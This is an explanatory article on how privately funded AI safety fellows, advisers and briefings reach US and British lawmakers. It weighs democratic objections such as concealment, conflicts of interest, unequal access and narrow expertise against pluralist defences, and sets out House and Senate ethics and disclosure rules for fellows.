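# AI safety networks' access to government and the question of democratic accountability

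## Who gains access and what critics object to

The AI safety network is a loose grouping of funders, nonprofits, researchers and advisers who prioritise catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Over the past several years its members have gained regular access to legislators and officials, mainly in the United States and Britain, and much of that access depends on private money. Critics argue that voters cannot see or control the resulting influence. Defenders answer that governments lack technical knowledge and have long relied on outsiders for it.

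In 2023, Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, had an AI fellow in his office, a temporary staff member paid by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a nonprofit that places people with technical backgrounds in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Heinrich had a large part in the Senate's work on AI rules. According to his office's *Heinrich Convenes Second Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum Focused on Innovation*, he founded and co-chaired the Senate AI Caucus and led that forum with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Bordelon (2023), a Politico reporter, found in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Rounds and Young also had Horizon fellows, although Young's worked on biosecurity. Photographs showed the fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices at an earlier forum that the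 senators had closed to the press and public. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decided policy and that the fellow always worked under senior aides.

The office had outside help besides Horizon's. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a law firm's notice, lists Heinrich and Rounds among the senators who took year-long AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society. Anyone trying to trace a line in an AI bill to one fellowship sponsor would have to distinguish between at least two programmes and the senator's permanent staff. The programmes are also not wholly separate, since Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a summary of tax data, records $150,000 in grants from Horizon to AAAS.

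### The funders and their reasons

Horizon's first funding came from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the network, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In its renaming announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) put the couple's giving to date at over $4 billion, for causes that include malaria vaccines, farm animals and housing reform as well as AI. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, names Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, as another backer of the same movement. Open Philanthropy has also funded organisations with much wider interests than AI catastrophe. RAND, a large policy research institute, received more than $15 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and Georgetown University's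 Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million in two grants from 2019 on.

Many of these people belong to the effective altruism movement or are close to it. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, a newspaper explainer, traces the movement to the philosopher Peter Singer. He argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save strangers abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. From the late 2000s, his readers put this into practice by comparing how much good charities did per dollar. Some philosophers in the movement then applied the argument to distance in time. They believe that people who will live centuries from now matter too, a view known as longtermism, and that extinction would be far worse than a disaster humanity survived, because no later generations would exist.

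Concern about AI entered partly through rationalism, a neighbouring movement that formed online around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Standard recounts that he was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. The fear is that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to keep them obedient to human instructions and values. A rough calculation shows why believers think even a small chance of this deserves so much money. If some work lowers the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves eight million of the eight billion people alive on average (0.001 × 8,000,000,000), before counting future generations. Coefficient Giving ranks causes by how many they affect and how deeply, how little other donors spend on them, and how much more money could achieve. It also argues that competing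 companies will spend too little on safety, because a company that advances AI collects the rewards at once while other people bear much of the risk.

The calculation depends on the probability, which nobody can measure the way a health charity measures lead in children's blood. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal estimates help less with goals such as reducing the risk of catastrophe from bioterrorism, where it relies on qualitative comparison instead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, questioned the basis, likelihood and certainty of these claims in comments to Bordelon.

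Effective altruism and the AI safety network overlap but are not the same. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. The distinction has become easier to overlook since September 2026, when several US officials attacked the movement by name (Nolan and Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026).

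### Three routes into government

Funded fellowships place people in public offices. A nonprofit selects and trains candidates, helps them find a host and pays them, while the host assigns the work. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page advertised the programme that Horizon later took over. The programme offered congressional fellows a stipend of $105,000, and the page listed "drafting legislation" among their likely activities. Such fellowships continue, and a notice on a Rutgers jobs site invited applications by the end of August 2026 for posts that begin in 2027.

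Advisory posts give experts a formal role in government, either as officials or as members of bodies that advise ministers or the president. Jason Matheny, who founded the Georgetown centre with Open Philanthropy's money, oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House before he became head of RAND. A public authority appoints these advisers, so they have an official standing that fellows lack. Critics ask how officials came to choose from such a small circle. Bordelon wrote in 2023 that researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

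People can also brief officials privately without holding a government post. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Bordelon and explained that the plan was not yet final. More recently, lawmakers have sought such briefings themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes a magazine report in which Nate Soares, a researcher who warns that AI could cause human extinction, describes a 2026 meeting with one representative. Soares says the meeting grew as about six members of Congress came through with urgent questions.

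### Five separate objections

Critics tend to run several complaints together. Each needs its own evidence, and one can hold where the others fail.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Bordelon that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask who stood behind them. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group funding foreign policy staff through an arm's-length foundation. The charge is weak for the first class of fellows, since Open Philanthropy published their names, backgrounds and placements, but it is stronger for later funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, of which $14 million came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both organisations host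 donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends a grant and the host's name appears in the filing. To prove concealment, a critic would have to show that people who dealt with a fellow could not have learned at the time who ultimately paid.

A conflict of interest exists when the private interest of a person or their sponsor could bias how that person carries out a public duty. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in OpenAI's rival Anthropic in 2021. When Bordelon wrote, the Open Philanthropy official in charge of AI policy grants sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should therefore avoid subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Moskovitz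 pledged to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy. A spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Open Philanthropy received no shares for the OpenAI grant and that money did not motivate the funders.

Board lists and investment records are enough to establish the conflict. Whether it did harm depends on whether the network's favoured policies help those companies. In 2023 the argument was about licensing, a proposal to require companies to get government permission to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that licences would entrench the few firms able to comply. Levine replied that rules for the most capable models would burden the richest companies and leave smaller ones free. Among the companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark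 opposed it because it looked like "picking winners".

Even with full disclosure and no tie to any company, some critics would still object that wealth gives some people more access to government than others. A couple with billions can pay for research centres, salaries and training, while most citizens can do little more than write a letter. Groups worried about civil rights, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, held their own Capitol Hill briefing in September 2023, but Raji told Bordelon that they could not match the other side's money or coordination. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot says that Horizon refuses money from anyone who appears to want specific policy outcomes. That rule answers only part of the objection, because a donor who asks for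 nothing still decides which field gets fellows. Evidence for the objection would have to compare spending and access across all sides of the debate, including technology companies.

Critics charge that the network's membership is narrow, and their best evidence comes from the funder's own recruitment. When Open Philanthropy announced the first round of its fellowship, it looked for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", and the Technology Policy Fellowship organisers asked applicants to explain how their plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals. Horizon has since said that it does not screen for belief in long-term AI risk. A 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite found effective altruists to be 68.8% male, 75% white and 32.4 years old on average, but it covered the movement rather than the fellows, some of whom have published criticism of the movement's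 fears about AI. A census of fellows' views and backgrounds would be better evidence. Some people who share the network's concerns also object to its narrowness. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that a handful of advocacy groups with one style of tactics dominate AI safety policy in Washington, just as employees of AI companies are about to have large sums to give.

Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared in 2023 that talk of extinction would crowd out Congress's attention to biased systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought that legislators would make only one serious attempt to address AI. RAND's spokesperson denied that the subjects compete. The objection holds only if attention to catastrophe caused attention to present harms to fall or grow more slowly. Testing this would require counts of hearings, bills and staff time over several years. The first fellows do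 not fit the objection neatly, since one on Open Philanthropy's list went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in civic technology.

Defenders usually argue that legislators without expert staff must rely on the companies they want to regulate, and that fellows provide independent knowledge until government can hire its own experts. The fellows work for elected officials, who still make the decisions, under a model that AAAS and other organisations already use.

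### Money, presence and influence

In much of the public argument, evidence of money or presence is treated as evidence of influence. A grant record is evidence of money. Open Philanthropy's entry for the first class of fellows gives an amount, $2,869,940, and a date, January 2022, which do not show what any fellow went on to do. A list of placements or a photograph from a closed meeting is evidence of presence. Influence means that an official did something he or she would not otherwise have done. Lazzaro (2023), who summarised the Politico findings for Fortune, wrote that the funder was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", though most of the findings concerned salaries, placements and grants.

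It is hard to show that a fellow influenced an office because offices and fellows choose each other. An office that already cares about AI is more likely both to want an AI fellow and to write an AI bill. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, his office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. The fellow may have persuaded Banks to introduce it, Banks may have wanted help with a plan of his own, or the fellow may have worked on something else.

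*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the partisan student newspaper the Stanford Review, alleges a premeditated campaign. It cites shared funders, past employers and accounts on effective altruism's online forum. These ties make contact likely, but showing that there was a plan would take evidence such as messages or minutes.

Statements by legislators come closer to showing influence. After Alstott and others testified to a Senate panel in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said that they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". He was responding to named witnesses at a public hearing, though "underscored" suggests he was already afraid. Stronger evidence would be a dated draft that an adviser wrote and a legislator adopted, a change of position that staff attribute to a particular briefing, or a comparison between offices that received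 a fellow and similar offices that wanted one but did not get one.

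## Democratic arguments for and against privately funded expertise

Proving that a fellow's advice changed a bill would not by itself show that the influence was undemocratic, because legislators often change their minds on outside advice. A critic would also need an account of what democracy requires and how this influence falls short. Political philosophers have developed several such accounts, mostly to address schools, campaign money or scientific advice rather than AI.

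### Political equality

Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, defines philanthropy as voluntary giving for broadly public purposes by people who receive no payment in return. In an interview for the Prindle Institute's *Philanthropy and Democracy* (2022), she sets aside whether particular donors are good people and considers who should control public decisions. Applied to AI, her argument has these steps:

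1. Citizens of a democracy should share control, as equals, of the decisions that affect them in common.
2. A government's rules for advanced AI are decisions of this kind.
3. A donor who pays for expertise in government gains more control over those rules than other citizens have, and the public has not authorised it.
4. The donor's influence is therefore undemocratic, even if the donor means well and the rules turn out to be good.

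Her central example is the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, which offered money to states applying for federal education grants if they could show they were following the foundation's priorities for school reform. Nobody took a bribe, and the officials presumably wanted more resources for their schools, but the foundation's money made its preferences count for more than a voter's. Saunders-Hastings's article *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) extends the criticism to gifts that never pass through a public body. Reckhow (2023), reviewing Saunders-Hastings's book on the subject, *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, quotes her as saying that the wealthy need not corrupt a political process if they can "bypass it altogether".

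Rob Reich, another political theorist, begins by asking what attitude a liberal democracy should take towards a person's wish to give money away (*Book Forum on Reich's Just Giving*, 2018). He points out that people in some earlier periods had no general permission to create a general-purpose foundation, and that prominent people distrusted giving by the very rich. On this view, the public grants foundations the freedom to choose their own aims and can attach conditions to it. Theodore Lechterman similarly argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity* that citizens lose joint control of their common affairs when donors take them over.

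The claim that payment gives donors control is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. A state that refused the Gates Foundation's terms gave up money it wanted. A senator who takes a Horizon fellow accepts no stated policy condition, and one who declines gives up a single temporary staff member. The donor does control the subject, since free technology fellows make it cheaper for Congress to work on technology than on rural hospitals.

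Democracy cannot require everyone to have exactly the same influence. A Nobel laureate and the head of a large union both have more than most people, and officials have good reason to listen to them because the laureate can offer evidence and the union leader has members. Wealth alone gives officials no such reason. Privately funded expertise mixes good and bad reasons for influence. A fellow may know a great deal about machine learning, which is a good reason for a senator to listen, but a donor's money helped determine which of the many people with relevant knowledge reached the senator's office.

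Donors might answer that extinction would kill them too. Steven Schuurman, a Dutch entrepreneur, reasoned similarly when he gave €1.25 million to Germany's Green Party in 2021. *Politics and Foreign Donations* (Bengtson and Timmer, 2026) recounts that he said the German election would affect the entire world because of climate change. By the same reasoning, everyone on earth would have a stake in American AI policy. This supports giving more people a say, but not giving a billionaire a larger one, since the poorest person alive stands to lose as much.

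Saunders-Hastings does not want governments to take over everything that donors do, because real governments often disregard people's interests. She suggests limiting tax deductions to gifts without restrictions on their use. For fellowships, this would favour donors who paid into a common fund and let Congress choose the subjects and the fellows. The obvious drawback is that a donor who cares about catastrophe would have little reason to contribute. Reckhow finds the book's practical remedies generally thin, because many rely on donors to restrain themselves.

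Saunders-Hastings also warns against paternalism, which means influencing people for their own good in the belief that they are less able to decide for themselves. This concern applies only partly to the AI safety network. Trying to stop a company from endangering the public is not paternalistic, because it protects people from the company. It would be paternalistic, however, to keep citizens out of the debate for fear that they might panic or misunderstand.

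### Secrecy and dependence

Scholars usually define political corruption as an official's breach of public rules for private gain. Warren (2004), in *What Does Corruption Mean in a Democracy?*, argues that this definition works for bureaucracies with well-defined duties but poorly for politics, where people still dispute what the rules and common purposes should be. He proposes defining corruption as duplicitous exclusion, which can occur without a bribe or a broken law. City Ethics, a site on local government ethics, quotes his short version, "the secretive or deceptive exclusion of those affected by decisions" from influence over them.

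A critic who accuses the AI safety network of corruption in this sense must show that some people lost a chance to influence a decision that affects them, and that someone caused this through concealment or misrepresentation. The known episodes seldom meet both conditions. Senators openly closed their AI forum to the public in 2023, and anyone could object. Civil rights groups that could not match the network's budget were at a disadvantage, but this is a problem of inequality and required no deception. A donor-advised fund can hide the source of a grant, but readers who do not know who paid for a proposal can still point out its errors.

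The licensing plan that Jeff Alstott shared privately with congressional staffers comes closest. Outsiders could lobby on licensing in general but could not respond to a plan they had not read. RAND's explanation that the plan was unfinished is reasonable for an early draft, but it would be a poor excuse if the text had become a bill before opponents saw it.

Warren (2006) notes in *Political Corruption as Duplicitous Exclusion* that some political scientists have argued a little corruption helps democracies by getting round cumbersome rules. A milder version of this defence applies to confidential briefings, where officials may admit what they do not understand. Warren's definition of corruption allows such conversations, provided the participants do not use deception to deny others a chance to be heard.

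Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, traces corruption to improper dependence. His main example, in *Republic, Lost* (2011), is campaign finance. He argues that Congress should depend on the people, but its members also need donations from a small minority. They learn to keep those donors satisfied, and Congress becomes less responsive to voters even though no member takes a bribe. In *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, Thompson (2018) discusses Lessig's theory alongside Warren's and distinguishes both from bribery and similar crimes.

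Free staff make an office dependent on a funder, as campaign money can, only if the office would struggle without them. A senator who loses a fellow loses some help with one subject, which is less serious than losing major donors and possibly the next election. The comparison with campaign money would be closer if Congress had almost no AI experts of its own and a single foundation paid for most of the experts on loan, but the AAAS programme already gives offices an alternative. A fellow may depend on the funder more than the office does, particularly if the fellow's next job is likely to be at another organisation it funds. This could influence the fellow's advice without any instruction from the funder, and the office might never notice.

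### Experts and the choice of aims

Thomas Christiano gives fellowships their best philosophical support in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012). He starts from the economist Anthony Downs's point that one vote hardly ever decides an election, so a busy citizen has little self-interested reason to study policy. Christiano's solution is a division of labour. Citizens stay "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims, meaning what they value for its own sake and the trade-offs they accept between those things. Parties combine these aims into packages, legislators bargain over them, and experts work out how to achieve them and what the consequences would be. He counts political staffers among the experts. If the experts faithfully serve the aims citizens have chosen, they can shape laws while citizens remain equals.

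Experts may of course pursue aims of their own, and politicians may be unable to recognise good science. Christiano relies on four safeguards against this:

- Solidarity. People who share political aims can trust one another on matters they cannot check.
- Overlapping understanding. An economist explains a finding to a policy analyst, who explains it to a staffer, and so on down to voters, although some detail goes missing at each step.
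- Competition. Rival parties and their experts have a reason to expose each other's mistakes.
- Sanctions. Experts can lose their reputations, staffers their jobs and politicians their seats.

A technology fellow in a senator's office can link researchers and legislators by reading a machine-learning paper and explaining what it means for a bill.

Christiano's scheme works well when people can separate aims from means, which is hard to do with extinction risk. Cremer and Kemp, two scholars of existential risk, made this point in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of research in their field, and expanded on it in a 2024 edition. In that edition, they accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, but expect much less agreement on which risks are worth taking to prevent it.

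A rule might lower the probability of extinction by one in ten million but cause 10,000 deaths by delaying new medicines. An expert who counts only the eight billion people alive today would expect the rule to save 800 lives (0.0000001 × 8,000,000,000) and would reject it. Another expert might include future generations. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate by Jason Matheny, later the head of RAND, of 10 million billion future people even if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, the same rule would save a billion lives on average (0.0000001 × 10,000,000,000,000,000). The experts agree about the rule's effects on the risk and on medicine but disagree about how much future people should count. In Christiano's scheme, citizens make that choice.

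Disagreement among scientists adds to the difficulty. Christiano allows a politician to act on any theory that has substantial support among experts, even without understanding why it is better than its rivals. In a settled science, experts have ruled out most theories. But AI researchers disagree so strongly about the risk of extinction that a politician can find respectable support for very different policies, and the choice may depend on which experts the politician happens to hear from.

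In *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, Ivanković (2015) objects that people often decide differently depending on how the same options are worded. He adds that citizens mostly choose between packages of aims that others have prepared. An adviser could describe the same risk as a one in six chance of catastrophe or a five in six chance of avoiding it. One in six is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century. Existential catastrophe includes permanent collapse or tyranny as well as extinction, but Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly report the figure as the chance of extinction.

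Competition between experts should correct such mistakes, but only if the experts are independent of each other. In the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, the book that contains Christiano's essay, Jane Mansbridge and her co-authors consider wealth especially harmful when it shifts the balance of reasons in many places at once, such as campaigns, media, interest groups and university research. This objection applies even if no single fellow has great influence. If the same donor pays for a study, the think tank that promotes it and the staffer who summarises it, a senator may mistake one funder's priorities for agreement among three independent experts.

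### Critiques of the AI safety field

Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which shaped the early study of existential risk. Its followers are longtermists who favour exploring enhanced or posthuman forms of life and want to maximise total well-being. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built these ideas into his definition of existential risk, which includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this. They conclude that a small group with such unusual values should not have privileged influence over dangers that threaten everyone.

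Cremer and Kemp's evidence about values is indirect. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes, and a 2007 survey of 760 transhumanists, 90% of whom were men. Neither survey covered the public or the people who advise governments, and Cremer and Kemp call for more research on public opinion. They also call the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group of decision-makers that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. That definition would also include a panel of epidemiologists with power over vaccine policy.

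People can also support the same policy for different reasons. A voter who has never thought about posthumans may want companies to test dangerous models as much as any longtermist does. The field's values become a democratic problem when a recommendation depends on them. Cremer and Kemp point to an essay in which Bostrom argues that preventing catastrophe might require surveilling and policing everyone, an idea that some people would welcome and others would find appalling. They also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. They note that during the Cold War, the danger of sudden attack led the United States to give the president alone the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

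One of their complaints is now out of date. They objected that leading writers on existential risk recommended research into safe AI and dismissed stopping its development as impossible or undesirable. Transformer's 2026 commentary *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentions the campaign group PauseAI and a protest called Stop the AI Race, so part of the wider movement now demands a halt.

As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the factual study of catastrophes from the ethics of the future, diversify the field and democratise its policy recommendations. Defenders can reply that every field attracts people who care about its subject, and that society may benefit when different groups specialise in different problems. They can also argue that public control of grants would make it hard to fund neglected problems. These replies are convincing for research, but less so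 when people from the field move into posts that cover all of AI policy, where officials must divide their time among catastrophic risks, discrimination, jobs and copyright.

In her forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer writes that she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish their critique and whether funders would then refuse to support them. This is one side's account, and fear of losing a grant does not prove that a funder withheld one. But a dominant funder can discourage dissent without intending to if researchers have few other places to apply.

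Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, criticised the field's idea of safety in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They argued that its technical agenda could not limit AI's dangers and called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. They also noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting teams that dealt with harms from existing products. The meaning of "safety" affects whom governments consult. If ministers take it to include preventing discrimination as well as keeping machines under human control, they will need lawyers, sociologists and people whom the systems have harmed, as well as computer scientists. Stanford Ethics in Society, in its account of a workshop that Lazar co-organised, notes that much AI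 safety work leaves out community advocacy groups.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that AI safety should cover every harm from AI systems and that people should judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits. Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund told Semafor for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) that the wide definition was a "purposeful confusion of terms" by people obsessed with diversity. He offered no evidence about their motives, but extinction would be a vastly greater harm than biased image generators. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's position allows for this difference, since preventing extinction could still deserve the most money on its merits if extinction is likely enough.

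In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors examine how the AI safety field reproduces itself. They describe it as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and trace it through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They open with the example of a student who joins a university club, reads its recommended books and forums, and chooses a career to match. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) draws on their work to argue that this culture drives research and policy. Ahmed and her co-authors chose not to study rival communities in depth, so their findings cannot show that this one is more closed than, for example, academic economics.

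Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities avoided some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. Christiano's scheme depends on experts caring about their reputation among critical peers, but researchers who share funders, forums and prizes with their reviewers have less to fear from outside criticism.

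### The pluralist defence

Pluralists believe that a free society should divide power among many organised groups, none of which has to represent everyone. People may join together to persuade officials, even if their opinions are unpopular. Legislators need knowledge they cannot produce themselves, and they are free to ignore any advice they receive. Voters can remove legislators, and a group's opponents can organise in the same way. If all this is true, neither a nonprofit that pays for expert staff nor its donor is doing anything undemocratic.

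The democratic case for privately funded expertise is stronger when legislators do not understand AI. Citizens may vote for safe technology and good jobs, but their legislature may then pass a law that achieves neither. Christiano regards this as a democratic failure as well as a practical one, because citizens' aims no longer guide what government does. If every nonprofit withdrew, officials would still hear from companies. Political scientists who see lobbying as a legislative subsidy also argue that outside help mostly lets legislators do more of what they already wanted to do.

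Early warnings also tend to come from small groups. If officials refused to discuss a danger until most voters believed in it, they might learn of it too late. According to Reckhow, Saunders-Hastings acknowledges that donors can help people whom the government unjustly neglects, make up for weak public capacity and try untested ideas. Reich himself defends foundations in *Just Giving* partly because they can pay for long-term experiments that companies and elected governments avoid. This argument is especially strong for future generations, who have no vote, money or lobbyists and depend on people alive today to raise their interests.

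Critics can accept most of this and still find gaps. Everyone has the same legal right to organise, but few can pay for dozens of fellows. Christiano's own version of pluralism requires groups diverse enough to represent the range of interests in society and to prevent any one of them from dominating the experts. Organisations that share a funder do not meet this requirement, however many there are. Elected officials do decide, but only among the options put before them, and voters cannot punish an official for relying on bad advice that voters never hear about. Future people cannot dismiss a spokesperson who gets their interests wrong, so a donor who claims to act for them still needs permission from people alive today.

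The argument from ignorance shows that officials need experts, but not who should pay for them. Congress could hire its own. Until it does, an office may have to choose between a privately funded fellow and nobody, and the fellow is usually better. But free help also makes it easier for Congress to put off hiring. Saunders-Hastings describes a similar danger in international aid, where outside donors who provide public goods can prevent democratic accountability from developing.

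### Objections to every foundation and objections to this network

The equality argument applies to every large foundation that pays for policy work, whatever its politics. A critic who uses it against Coefficient Giving should also object to the Gates Foundation's work on schools. Warren's and Lessig's arguments depend on conduct and circumstances, so they can apply to one briefing or grant without applying to the rest of an organisation's work.

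The AI safety network differs from most foundation programmes in degree, and its money is unusually concentrated. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for potential risks from AI by December 2021, not all of it for existential risk. The same funder also paid for research centres and fellowships, at first favouring applicants who shared its priorities. Experts on the subject must also make judgements about values that the public has hardly discussed. These features can change. If several funders with different priorities supported AI fellows, and selection no longer favoured one outlook, the remaining objection would mostly be the general one to the influence of wealth.

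### Four tests

These arguments suggest four tests for any particular fellow, adviser or briefing: disclosure, contestability, official control and openness to rival views.

An arrangement passes the disclosure test if the public can learn who paid, who advised and on what subject before officials decide. A funder can obey every disclosure rule and still fail this test by leaving voters unable to trace the money. Open Philanthropy came close to passing when it published a list of the first fellows. A grant that appears only under the name of a donor-advised fund fails unless the recipient names the donor.

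Contestability means that people who disagree with a proposal can see it and respond while officials can still change it. A confidential draft can meet this standard if a public version follows in time. Even a public consultation can fall short if only well-funded groups can afford to take part, in which case officials may have to seek out the others.

To control an adviser's work, a public official should set the adviser's tasks, have some independent way to check the work and be able to end the arrangement without great difficulty. Even if the adviser has an official supervisor, the office lacks this control when the funder directs the work or nobody else there understands the subject.

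Openness to rival views is harder to measure. Officials should hear from experts who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much is worth giving up to prevent it. The number of organisations is a poor measure if most have the same donor. Better evidence would be how many fellows and grantees have publicly rejected their funder's views, and whether they could still get funding afterwards.

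## Rules and disclosure for fellows, lobbyists and advisers

American rules mostly concern who pays and supervises an adviser, and they depend heavily on where the adviser works. If a nonprofit pays someone to work on AI bills in a Senate office, the senator must file a public report naming the payer and the amount. The House requires no such report. A scholar who emails a draft bill to both a Senate office and a House office may not have to disclose anything.

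### Fellows in federal agencies

Section 209 of the federal criminal code forbids executive-branch employees to accept outside pay for their government work, and forbids outsiders to offer it. The worry is that officials who are also paid privately will favour the private payer. The ban does not cover Congress, and it exempts some temporary and unpaid officials.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a university, a state government or certain kinds of nonprofit to lend an employee to a federal agency. The lender can go on paying the employee, or the agency can repay some or all of the cost. The loan lasts up to two years, and the head of the agency may extend it by up to two more. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is to offer advice, research, teaching or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. Federal conflict-of-interest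 law applies during the loan, so the employee must stay out of matters that would affect the lender's finances.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* cites the 1970 Act as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in agencies. The statute does not support this for the offices of senators and representatives. In the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, "Federal agency" covers executive agencies, military departments, courts and certain bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the House, the Senate or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office has little in common with those bodies. Fellows in Congress instead work under House and Senate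 ethics rules.

### Fellows in Congress

The House has banned private support for official work since 1977. The commission that proposed the ban wanted a "wall" between official and unofficial money, and the House soon extended the ban to free labour. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) exempts fellowships that mainly serve the fellow's education and give no undue advantage to special interests. It defines a fellow as someone in an established mid-career programme who still receives pay from a sponsoring employer. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for the programme that sends them.

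House fellows should not receive duties that bring the sponsor any "direct or indirect benefit", apart from what the fellow learns. In one of the manual's examples, the Science Committee may accept a scientist on a year's loan from a drug company if she does not work on legislation that directly benefits the company. The examples concern employers, programme sponsors and foreign governments, and none involves a donor who wants a policy for moral reasons and would make no money from it. A lawyer could argue either that such a donor gains nothing from an AI bill or that getting the law one wants is a benefit.

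The manual says that paid fellows should follow the same rules as House employees, but acknowledges that the House cannot technically enforce its rules against people it does not employ. It recommends that offices ask fellows to promise good conduct. In practice, the risk falls on the member. In the 1990s the committee found that one representative's "informal advisor" had broken its guidelines because his help was not part of a clearly defined educational programme.

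The Senate also requires that a fellowship mainly benefit the fellow. Its definition fits the AI safety network's programmes more easily, since the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) expressly includes people on fellowships sponsored by a foundation. The committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* gives two versions of its restriction on conflicts of interest. One bars fellows funded mainly by a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interest. The other applies to any programme with an outside funder and bars fellows from working on issues related to "the interest(s) of that entity". The narrower version might not cover a nonprofit with several donors. Read literally, the broader one could stop a fellow from working on AI if the sponsor exists to improve AI policy.

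The Senate is much stricter than the House about disclosure. Senators must report any assistant with outside pay who works at least eight hours a week for more than four weeks in a year. They give the source and amount of the pay on the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). They file this form near the start of the fellowship, each quarter and when the fellow leaves, and the Senate makes it public. Full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Those who stay more than 60 days must disclose their personal finances if they earn at least $150,160 a year, the threshold for 2025. The $105,000 stipend that Open Philanthropy once advertised was well below that threshold.

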